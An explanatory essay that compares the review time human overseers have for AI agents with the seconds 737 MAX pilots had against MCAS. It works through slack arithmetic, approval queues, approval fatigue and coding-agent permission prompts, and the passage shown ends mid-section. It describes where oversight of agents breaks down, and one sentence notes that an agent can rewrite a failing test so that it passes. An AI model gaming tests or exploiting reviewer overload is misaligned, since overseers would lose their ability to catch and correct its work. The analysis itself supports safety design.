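# Review time for AI agents compared with the seconds pilots had against MCAS

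## How to compare the time a human overseer has

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person follows what the system does and can stop it, correct it or reverse its effects. Sometimes there is too little time for this. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic trim function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. According to Broderick's *ALPA Supports Common Boeing 737 MAX Flight Deck*, Boeing's certification analysis wrongly assumed that pilots would react quickly to a runaway stabilizer, and the crews did not have time to assess the problem and intervene.

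The MCAS crashes look like a warning to anyone who expects people to catch AI mistakes. Pilots had seconds to respond, whereas a person reviewing an AI agent's work often has minutes, hours or days. But whether reviewers can prevent harm also depends on how long they need, so longer deadlines alone don't show that the aviation comparison overstates how hard their job is.

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as breaking its goal into sub-tasks, calling outside software, carrying out intermediate steps without asking about each one, changing things beyond itself (sending emails, writing files, executing transactions) and adjusting its plan to the results. One of the paper's examples is a finance agent that extracts data from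 an invoice, checks it against a purchase order, routes it for approval and triggers the payment. Its overseer might be the clerk who approves the payment, an operator who watches several agents and has a stop button, or an auditor who reads the log the following week. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an overseer needs authority, skill, willingness to step in, a correct picture of the situation and an intervention that is still feasible at that moment.

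*When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the chairs of the International AI Safety Report, contrasting chatbots with agents that can "work on a problem for you for hours, days". He takes this as a reason to expect less oversight. Those hours are the length of the whole task, and the overseer has less time than that to judge each step. An agent that works all night may take hundreds of actions before morning, and any one of them may be over in a second.

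### Slack

A fair comparison needs two durations with the same starting point. *Response time* runs from the start of a fault to an effective human action: someone must detect that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a remedy, and act. *Time to irreversible harm* runs from the start of the fault or wrong action until nobody can prevent or undo the damage any longer. *Slack* is the difference:

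$$\text{slack} = \text{time to irreversible harm} - (\text{time to detect} + \text{time to understand} + \text{time to act})$$

If slack, the time available minus the time needed, is negative, the person cannot prevent the harm, however conscientious they are. A pilot who has ten seconds and needs four is better placed than a reviewer who has two days and needs three days.

Human-factors engineers already do this subtraction under other names. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah call the interval from a trigger to the hazardous event the *available operational time window*. They subtract the time the operator takes to complete the procedure and call the remainder the "procedure buffer time". They count the machine's own delay, such as the time a car takes to brake, as part of the response time. For an agent,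 the time to act should likewise include the delay between a stop command and the connected systems actually stopping.

Both intervals vary from one occasion to the next, so Sherry and Bashatah count how often the operator finishes too late and accept a design only if that happens in fewer than 0.1% of cases. A system with two hours of slack on average would fail their test if one response in fifty came a day late. Their work on accidents involving automated vehicles also shows why it matters whether the problem was the operator's response or the time available. In three of the ten rear-end collisions with usable data, the operator should have braked harder. In the other seven, no intervention was possible because avoiding the crash required a deceleration of more than 0.7 g. Training might therefore have helped in only the first three.

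Nuclear engineers divide the response into more parts. In Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, the time required includes the delay before any cue reaches the operator, the time to diagnose the problem, and the time to carry out the remedy. Comparing that total with the time available gives a "time margin". The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has funded work on the probability that an operator needs longer than the time available, and it wants timed demonstrations for manual actions during fires. An American standard listed by GlobalSpec sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic system must. In this field, having half an hour available is weak evidence that an operator can respond in time unless someone has measured how long the response takes.

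### Where the extra time comes from

Overseers of AI agents have extra time either when an action waits for their review or when it goes ahead but its harm builds slowly enough, or stays reversible long enough, for them to respond.

Making the agent wait is the better of the two options, and aviation has no equivalent because nobody can pause a falling aircraft. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the relevant action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The action can do no damage while it is paused, so if the delay itself hurts nobody, the time to irreversible harm is as long as the organisation is willing to wait.

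But a pause secures a given amount of time per decision only while the queue is short. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, writes the backlog as

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

where $Q_t$ is the review time that the backlog still requires, $A_t$ the review time that newly admitted work requires, and $K$ the time that reviewers have in each period. If $A_t$ exceeds $K$ on average, the backlog grows without bound. Take one reviewer with 480 minutes a day and requests that need six minutes each. The ceiling is eighty requests. At ninety a day the backlog grows by an hour every day, and after twenty working days a new request has twenty hours of other people's requests ahead of it.

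Waits can grow long well before requests reach the maximum rate reviewers can handle, because requests arrive unevenly. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, uses the standard queueing result that the expected wait is the probability of having to wait divided by the reviewers' spare capacity. For one reviewer who clears ten requests an hour on average, with random arrivals and review times, this gives a mean wait of 6 minutes at five requests an hour, 24 minutes at eight, 54 minutes at nine and almost ten hours at 9.9.

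Besanson compares this wait with the "reversibility window", the time within which someone can still undo the action without compounding cost. If no reviewer answers within the window, the system denies the action. In his worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager. If the single reviewer above had that job at eight orders an hour, the wait would often exceed that limit. The rule protects the money, but good orders lapse unread, and the company then has to hire more reviewers or send them fewer orders.

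Reviewers can also speed up, so a specified deadline doesn't show how long they spend on each request. If one person clears 400 requests in an eight-hour day, each gets 72 seconds on average, even if the paused action could safely wait two days. The companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Perplexity and Anthropic on "approval fatigue", in which users get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve without scrutiny. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats reviewer attention as a budget. Under this approach, an organisation sets a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and tracks the age of the queue, the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, it slows or pauses agents, or adds reviewers.

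When the agent acts first, the weak point is detection, because the overseer's time starts running at the action, before anyone knows there is something to review. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the favourable example of a bank that misses a fraud in real time but may still catch it soon enough to reverse the transaction. They argue that all oversight depends on being able to detect failures, and warn that detection may come late, sometimes because feedback masks the error. In predictive policing, for example, software can send officers to a district where they then record crimes, and those records seem to confirm the prediction.

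An invented example shows how much detection time matters. Suppose an agent corrupts a customer database, the company keeps backups for seven days, and diagnosis and repair take one day. An alarm within an hour would leave nearly six days of slack. A monthly audit would find the corruption after fifteen days on average, so the slack would be minus nine days.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that kill switches and rollbacks may fail against agents that take consequential and irreversible actions, and that oversight is difficult in practice when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale. The objection is weak when a company can restore a file from a backup, but strong when an agent has emailed a trade secret to a competitor, because the company cannot recall it. Whether an agent's work is reversible therefore depends on the particular action and on whether somebody has built and tested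 a way to undo it.

### Before, during and after the action

Manheim and Homewood distinguish between people in the loop, who can approve an action before the agent takes it, people on the loop, who supervise the agent live and can stop it, and people after the loop, who review the record afterward. The inputs to the formula differ for each arrangement.

| Form of oversight | What the agent does meanwhile | What sets the time to irreversible harm | What tends to use it up |
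|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Waits | How long the organisation lets the action wait | The queue |
| Live supervision with a stop control | Keeps acting | How fast the action does damage | Noticing and understanding |
| After-the-fact review | Has already acted | How long the harm stays reversible | Detection lag |

An agent may show an approval prompt without waiting for the answer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if the agent has already taken an irreversible action before it asks. The agent has to pause before the step that does the damage, which may come earlier than the step that looks important.

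Live supervision is the form of oversight closest to a pilot's in the cockpit. Manheim and Homewood say its feasibility depends on how fast the system acts and the harm occurs, compared with human attention and reaction time. They cite fuel injection in a car as too fast for anyone to supervise this way. Web agents are slower. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, had a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. That can work for one agent on one screen, but a person overseeing twenty agents can stop any of them while watching only one.

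After-the-fact review can be worth doing even when slack is negative. Manheim and Homewood point out that it gives managers a reason to reduce risks in advance, helps prevent the same failure from recurring and warns other firms. But these benefits apply to later cases, and an organisation that relies on after-the-fact review to prevent harm in the current case needs positive slack.

### A payment on hold and a payment that settles at once

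In a hypothetical case, a fraudster alters the bank details on an invoice, and a finance agent pays €30,000 into the wrong account. An employee who checks new payees notices after six hours. She spends 45 minutes confirming that the details are false and another 15 minutes getting the bank to cancel the payment, so her total response time is seven hours.

If the bank holds payments to new payees for 24 hours, then

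$$24 - (6 + 0.75 + 0.25) = +17 \text{ hours.}$$

If the payment settles at once and is final, then

$$0 - (6 + 0.75 + 0.25) = -7 \text{ hours.}$$

The employee is equally competent in both versions. Working faster would not help her in the version with instant settlement, because even if she did everything within a minute of the payment, she would be too late to stop it. Requiring her approval before payment would help, because the agent could not send the money until she had looked at the invoice.

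The 24-hour hold is also less generous than approval, even though both make the payment wait. If nobody answers a request for approval, the money stays where it is. If nobody responds to the hold, it expires and the bank pays. Suppose that an automatic check flags the payment immediately, but forty other flagged payments are ahead of it, each takes 45 minutes, and the staff work through them one at a time around the clock. The employee opens the file after 30 hours. Counting that wait as time to detect, since no person knows of the fault before then,

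$$24 - (30 + 0.75 + 0.25) = -7 \text{ hours.}$$

If thirty payments had been ahead of this one instead of forty, the reviewer would have had half an hour to spare. With forty ahead, she is seven hours late, just as late as she was for the payment that settled at once. Yet the company's managers could truthfully say that their reviewers have a full day.

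## The 737 MAX: the response time assumed and the time crews had

Boeing's safety case for MCAS assumed that if a false command pushed the nose down, the pilots would stop it before it endangered the aircraft. Boeing's engineers allowed about four seconds for that. Neither of the crews that crashed settled on the right remedy nearly that quickly, although both had minutes to look for it.

### What MCAS did

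An airliner's tail has a small wing called the horizontal stabilizer. A motor tilts it slowly to balance the aircraft so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. Pilots call this trimming. The elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabilizer, move with the column and make the quick corrections. If the stabilizer tilts too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull hard just to fly level, and eventually the elevators cannot compensate.

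The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, explains in its review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) that these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations permit at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to make the column feel heavier in those conditions by tilting the stabilizer nose-down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

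Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, took part in the inquiries into both crashes. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a false high reading led to this sequence:

1. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down for nine or ten seconds.
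2. A pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which stopped or reversed the movement.
3. The pilot released the switches.
4. Five seconds later, because the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down again.

MCAS could keep repeating its command for as long as the sensor stayed wrong. According to the FAA, a trim input of any length reset the function, so a pilot who trimmed the nose back up also started the countdown to the next command. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. Suppose MCAS tilts the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot trims back only 2 degrees each time. After five rounds, the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of position, as if the pilot had left one whole command uncorrected.

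To end the cycle, the crew had to flip two cutout switches on the control stand, which disconnected the trim motor, and then trim by hand. Those are the last steps of the runaway stabilizer procedure, after holding the column firmly and disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle if they are on.

### Two meanings of "ten seconds"

According to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a study by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, FAA guidance gives a test pilot at least one second to recognise a failure and then one to three seconds, depending on the phase of flight, before starting to recover. Boeing's four seconds combine the one second for recognition with the longest delay of three seconds. People who retell the crashes often say that the pilots had ten seconds to respond, which is longer than the guidance allowed.

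Sources differ on what the four seconds covers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes it as the time in which pilots should recognise a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure. In the guidance as GAMA reports it, the four seconds end when the pilot begins to act.

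The ten-second figure comes from a 2012 Boeing simulator session in which two pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot keeps tightening a turn. One, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure that would probably kill several people and destroy the aircraft. A Boeing engineer then asked colleagues by email whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* pointed out that this email, which the committee released, showed Boeing had evidence of the problem long before the first crash.

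Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing engineers repeated the finding in six internal coordination sheets. At least four authorised representatives, Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, prepared, reviewed, approved or received those sheets. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing could not locate any record of sharing the sheets. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer said he learned of the finding in 2020, while preparing for his interview with committee staff. According to a passage of the committee's report quoted in Business Jet Traveler, Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the finding, though the staff called the omission "inconceivable and inexcusable".

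If ten seconds was the deadline, a pilot who reacted in four had

$$10 - 4 = +6 \text{ seconds}$$

of slack, and the slower pilot had less than none. But two simulator runs cannot fix a deadline. They show that it fell somewhere after the first pilot's four seconds and before the moment when the second pilot reached the switch, which the engineers recorded only as "more than ten". The six seconds could really have been two, or eight. And four seconds wasn't a comfortable result either, since the engineers still rated the failure "hazardous" in that manoeuvre, one grade below catastrophic.

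The other ten-second figure is how long a motor ran during a single MCAS command on the Lion Air flights. It is close to the time a pilot took to respond in a simulator only by coincidence.

The rate at which the stabilizer moved shows why it matters to keep them apart. Bellamy (2019) quotes the international panel that reviewed the certification as giving the rate of an MCAS command as 0.27 degrees per second. After four seconds the stabilizer would have moved

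$$0.27 \times 4 = 1.08 \text{ degrees},$$

which is the "little over 1 degree" that Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without trouble. After nine seconds the figure is 2.43 degrees and after ten it is 2.7. Since the commands stopped by themselves at about that point, the limit on a single command must have been roughly 2.5 degrees. A pilot who did nothing for ten seconds therefore faced about two and a half times as much tilt as Boeing had assumed. If he went on doing nothing, the stabilizer stayed where it was, because only the release of the trim switch set off a new command.

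In the 2012 session, by contrast, the engineers let the stabilizer run until the pilot stopped it. At 0.27 degrees per second, a pilot who took more than ten seconds would have let it move more than 2.7 degrees, slightly further than one MCAS command moved it. The session was also more than three years before Boeing gave MCAS more authority at low speed. The session is therefore good evidence that a trained test pilot could take more than ten seconds to reach the right switch, but weak evidence that one MCAS command, left alone for ten seconds after takeoff, would have brought down an aircraft.

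Repeated commands were the greater danger. Indonesian investigators found in a 737 MAX simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without correction. The House committee cites their final report on Lion Air 610 for this finding. By the arithmetic above, two activations amount to about five degrees of tilt.

### What the four seconds justified

Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time and rated an uncommanded MCAS activation in normal flight as major. That rating was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore helped to justify a design in which one broken sensor could activate MCAS, with no other protection if the crew needed longer than four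 seconds to respond.

Boeing checked the rating with pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But the NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated the fault that would cause this movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn that the wing is about to stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit. The simulator pilots got none of these warnings, so they faced one problem with one obvious symptom. A crew in service would have to work out which of several symptoms mattered.

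Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to examine how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause. That is a sensible way to test whether a pilot is strong and quick enough to counter the stabilizer. But it can't measure how long a pilot takes to understand the problem, because the test removes the competing explanations. Tests of the people overseeing an AI agent can make the same mistake.

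Boeing's engineers also had warnings about repeated MCAS activation. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim. One engineer asked what would happen with a faulty sensor, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot could fight the function "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he did not regard that as a safety matter. Participants in a meeting on 22 June decided that a redesign was unnecessary. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one. That would be true if pilots fully undid every MCAS command, but not if small errors were left to add up.

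### No studies behind the guidance

Boeing took the four-second assumption from existing guidance. For the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and civil aviation authorities in other countries looked for research that supported the guidance. It found none and could not tell what the figures were based on. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the assumptions dated back "decades" and that the panel wanted the FAA to establish appropriate times.

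The guidance makes sense for its original purpose. A test pilot who deliberately introduces a fault knows what is coming and which switch will end it. If he corrected it at once, the test would prove little, so the guidance requires him to wait. The panel's objection, as GAMA summarises it, was that manufacturers had turned this waiting period into a prediction about airline pilots on routine flights, who expect no fault. Manufacturers also had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they did not have to show that one second was long enough.

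There was evidence that pilots can take longer to respond than the guidance allows. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Those results may not apply to airline crews, who train far more. A 2013 NASA study is more relevant because it tested active airline pilots, and they took substantially longer than the guidance allows even when they expected the event. The panel added that modern aircraft can fail in subtle ways and that automation can hide a failure from the pilot, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*.

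### Three flights

The NTSB compared three flights on which a false sensor reading activated MCAS. Two were consecutive flights of the same aircraft with different crews. The NTSB took its timings from the investigators' preliminary reports. In the table, "nose-down commands" are movements that MCAS made on its own.

| | Lion Air, the flight before | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
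|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading above the right | About 20° | About 20° | Up to 59° |
| First nose-down command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Later commands | Several | One soon after the first, then more than 20 in about six minutes | Two in the NTSB's account (the House committee counts four activations in all) |
| Cutout switches | Used after several commands | No use reported | Used after the second command, later apparently reversed |
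| Outcome | Landed | All 189 on board died | All 157 on board died |

On the earlier Lion Air flight, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted for takeoff and continued for the rest of the flight. After the flaps came up, MCAS began to trim nose-down and the crew trimmed back. After several rounds, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself, and the captain moved the stabilizer trim switches to cutout. When he returned them to normal, the problem came back almost immediately, so he knew that something in the trim system was at fault and that the switches controlled it. He cut out the trim motor again, and the crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand.

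The next crew met the same fault. They asked a controller what altitude the radar showed, and later what speed, so they evidently suspected their instruments. The readings on the captain's side were in fact wrong. After the second MCAS command, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so this disabled it. If the crew had known this, the change would have been a strong clue. But most 737 MAX crews first learned that MCAS existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November, twelve days after the crash. The Lion Air pilots retracted the flaps again, and the commands resumed. They countered more than twenty of them, the last few only partly.

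By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to treat these symptoms as a runaway stabilizer. The first command lasted nine seconds. About three seconds after it ended, the captain trimmed back part of the way. The second command came five seconds after he finished. By then about 17 seconds had passed, not counting the time he spent trimming, and the crew had not yet reached for the cutout switches. He fully countered the second command, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the switches and moved them to cutout, which stopped the motor and left the stabilizer tilted nose-down.

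From then on the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief nose-up movements from the electric trim switches about 32 seconds before impact. The switches could have worked only if somebody had reconnected the motor. Five seconds after those movements, MCAS issued another command, and the aircraft began to pitch down. It crashed six minutes after takeoff.

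### Minutes overall, seconds at a time

These pilots all noticed quickly that something was wrong, because the stick shaker started at or just after takeoff, before MCAS had done anything. They also responded quickly. On Lion Air 610, MCAS issued more than twenty commands in about six minutes, so a new one began on average less than 18 seconds after the last. Five of those seconds were the pause after each correction. That left an average of at most 13 seconds for a command to run and for the crew to notice it and trim back, which they did repeatedly.

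The crew lacked a diagnosis. They had almost eight minutes between extending the flaps and the crash. If they had understood the problem after three minutes and taken ten seconds to reach the switches, they would have had more than four and a half minutes to spare. They did not find the cause before the crash, so their slack was negative even though they answered individual commands in seconds. The four-second rule did not account for this delay because it allowed only one second to recognise the failure.

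Competing alerts and indications slowed the diagnosis. According to the NTSB, a single bad sensor set off the stick shaker, made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, and led to growing forces on the column, and nothing in the cockpit indicated which problem to deal with first. Research cited by the agency suggests that competing alerts can overload people's attention and narrow their focus. The NTSB also saw a resemblance to Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the succession of messages in that cockpit did not help the crew identify the fault quickly or connect it with a procedure.

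Constant correction also left the crew less time to think. A pilot who has to trim every 18 seconds has little time for checklists, and his colleague is busy with the radio and the disagreeing instruments. The crew could therefore do much less in eight minutes than they could have without the interruptions.

The crew of Ethiopian 302 diagnosed the problem correctly, but too late for that to be enough. By the time they identified the right switches, the stabilizer was already out of position, and cutting out its motor did not move it back. The pilots then had to trim by hand while holding the aircraft level. The FAA knew of concerns that the trim wheel had been too heavy to turn during the accidents, and it required Boeing to analyse and test the forces before the 737 MAX could fly again. Boeing's results satisfied the regulations up to maximum operating speed, but they don't show how hard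 the wheel was to turn on the accident flight.

### Should trained crews have coped?

Boeing and some FAA officials thought pilots had what they needed to handle an MCAS failure. At a meeting with American Airlines pilots in November 2018, a Boeing official denied that MCAS had a single point of failure, saying that the trained pilot was part of the system and would act as its backup. He and his colleagues argued that the remedy was the same whatever moved the stabilizer, and that pilots already trained for it. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later told the House committee's staff that the flight deck's design philosophy relied on pilot intervention. The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from its emergency directive because it wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabilizer and not spend time troubleshooting an unfamiliar system.

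The facts partly support this view. The procedure worked on the earlier Lion Air flight, whose pilots knew no more about MCAS than the crew of the flight that crashed. On Ethiopian 302, somebody apparently reconnected the trim motor, although the FAA's directive told crews to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The FAA's 2020 review explicitly excluded airline maintenance and the effectiveness of pilot training because they were matters for other organisations, so it did not rule them out as causes. A workshop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft during an earlier repair.

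Still, the argument depends on a false MCAS activation looking like a runaway stabilizer, and pilots had good reason not to see it that way. In its analysis, Boeing expected crews to recognise continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to ten seconds, stopped, and started again later. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the cues differed significantly from those of a runaway and slowed the diagnosis. In her view, the directive gave pilots a long list of possible symptoms that did not single out MCAS, left them with a poor mental model of the system and failed to require training. A representative of the American Airlines pilots' union said the Lion Air crew hadn't known that the system was on the aircraft.

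A skilled, well-trained crew might have survived either flight, but a regulator should not count on that, because certification also has to cover weaker and unlucky crews. If MCAS had just met Sherry and Bashatah's limit of one late response in a thousand and each flight were independent, the chance of losing at least two aircraft in three such flights would have been about three in a million. Other crews may have met the same fault and dealt with it without anyone comparing their flights, and three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to reject one in a thousand. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were incorrect, CBS News reported.

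### The redesign

The FAA set the goal that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight should not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This was stricter than keeping the old MCAS function and training pilots to respond faster. In terms of the slack formula, the agency stopped trying to shorten the response time and asked Boeing to lengthen the time to irreversible harm until the response time hardly mattered.

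Boeing made three changes to MCAS itself, according to the FAA. First, the software now compares the readings from the two sensors, and MCAS ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On all three flights they differed by about 20 degrees or more, so this check would have kept MCAS from activating. Second, when MCAS does activate, it issues one nose-down command and cannot issue another until the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack. A pilot's use of the trim switches no longer resets it. Third, Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that the pilot can always control the nose with the column alone.

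The second change helps the pilot most. With the old software, a pilot who responded had to respond again five seconds later. With the new software, a pilot who trims back has dealt with that command and can spend the following minutes working out what went wrong. The third change protects a pilot who has not responded at all.

Reviewers also found a rare computer fault, unrelated to the sensors, that could have moved the stabilizer and required the pilot to respond quickly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous commands. It also revised or added eight emergency procedures, made the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors work on every 737 MAX, and proposed new training, which the FAA made mandatory for US airline pilots. This time the simulator evaluations used two-person crews that included airline pilots with different levels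 of experience, so the test crews were more like those who would fly the aircraft.

### Guidance on response time since 2020

Changing the rule of thumb for pilot response time on other aircraft has taken longer than redesigning the MAX. In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which provides for an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots, including how long they take to respond when a failure triggers several conflicting alerts. Once the FAA issues regulations following that review, it may not certify a new airliner unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about response time. Those assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method and take account of the scientific consensus among human-factors experts.

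The condition therefore takes effect only when those regulations exist. In May 2023 GAMA was still recommending that the industry develop a method for demonstrating realistic response times. It wanted tests that used representative pilots in realistic surroundings and accounted for surprise. It was willing to keep standard figures as long as someone checked them against the failure in question.

The FAA has carried out other parts of the law faster. Since November 2023 it has had an interim policy on the safety-critical information that manufacturers must submit, which it continued in *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*. A later notice, *N 8110.120*, refers to a further duty under the same law to check at several milestones whether changes during certification have made a system novel or unusual. Both are relevant to MCAS, because Boeing did not disclose the slow simulator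 result and did not update its certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016.

In August 2024 the FAA (2024) issued a rule that standardises how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems, including flight controls. The rule took effect on 26 September 2024. Its stated aim is to make those assessments more comprehensive and consistent, which is a different task from deciding how many seconds a pilot needs. On 26 June 2026 the agency proposed a wider revision of the certification standards for airliners. The US Department of Transportation describes the proposal as "deregulatory and relieving", with fewer exemptions and special conditions, and the FAA has since given the public more time to comment. It is unclear whether the requirement for realistic response times has taken effect.

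## Coding agents that wait for approval or code review

The 737 MAX pilots had to look for the fault while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A programmer who distrusts a coding agent's work can usually set it aside for a week without harm to anyone. If longer deadlines make human oversight easy anywhere, they should do so in coding. Coding is also the most common use of agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, found that software engineering made up nearly half of almost a million sampled tool calls, which are single actions an agent takes through other software.

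### From a proposed change to its users

A coding agent usually works on a branch, a separate copy of the code. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its branch into the main branch, the shared version from which programmers build their product. The change cannot affect customers until somebody merges it and releases the new version, so an overseer can take two days to understand it if necessary.

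A change may pass several checks before it reaches users, and they add time in different ways. The first is the permission prompt. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action. Before deleting a folder, for example, it waits for the user to answer, however long that takes. Unlike later checks, a prompt can therefore hold back commands that take effect immediately.

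Automated tests run the new code and compare the results with the expected ones. They don't extend anyone's deadline, but they can reveal a fault sooner. A broken login page, for example, can show up within minutes, while the change is still in its branch. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and an agent with permission to edit them can rewrite a failing test so that it passes. In code review, another programmer reads the change and either approves it or asks for revisions. If the company requires that approval, the change can't be merged until the reviewer gives it.

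After the merge, a company can release the new version to a small share of users first. Harm then accumulates more slowly, though it starts just as soon. Suppose an agent's change makes an online shop charge the wrong amount, the shop takes 10,000 orders an hour, and its staff can correct at most 500 wrong charges. The staff have three minutes before the damage exceeds what they can repair if every customer gets the new version, and five hours if only 1% do.

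Developers can undo a bad release by rolling back to the previous version, as long as that version still works. Rollback restores the code but doesn't refund any incorrect charges made while the bad release was live.

### What users do with permission prompts

Many users give up the review time that approval prompts offer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping.

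Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The interruptions are good evidence that experienced users are still paying attention, but weaker evidence that they catch dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Live supervision becomes more demanding as turns get longer. The median turn is easy to watch at about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

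Interrupting late does little harm if the user can undo what the agent has already done. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is a share of single actions, though, and agents take many of them. If every action carried the same independent chance, a run of 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action with probability

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

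Many coding runs probably contain no such actions, while some contain several. The estimate is also uncertain because Claude classified the actions, Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and the sample gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps, such as repeated file edits.

People were also less involved in the harder work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

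### Waiting time is not reading time

In a study of employment at the company published in October 2026, Anthropic found that Claude sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input" (quoted in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). At that rate, the agent in an hour-long session would work for about 12 minutes and wait for about 48.

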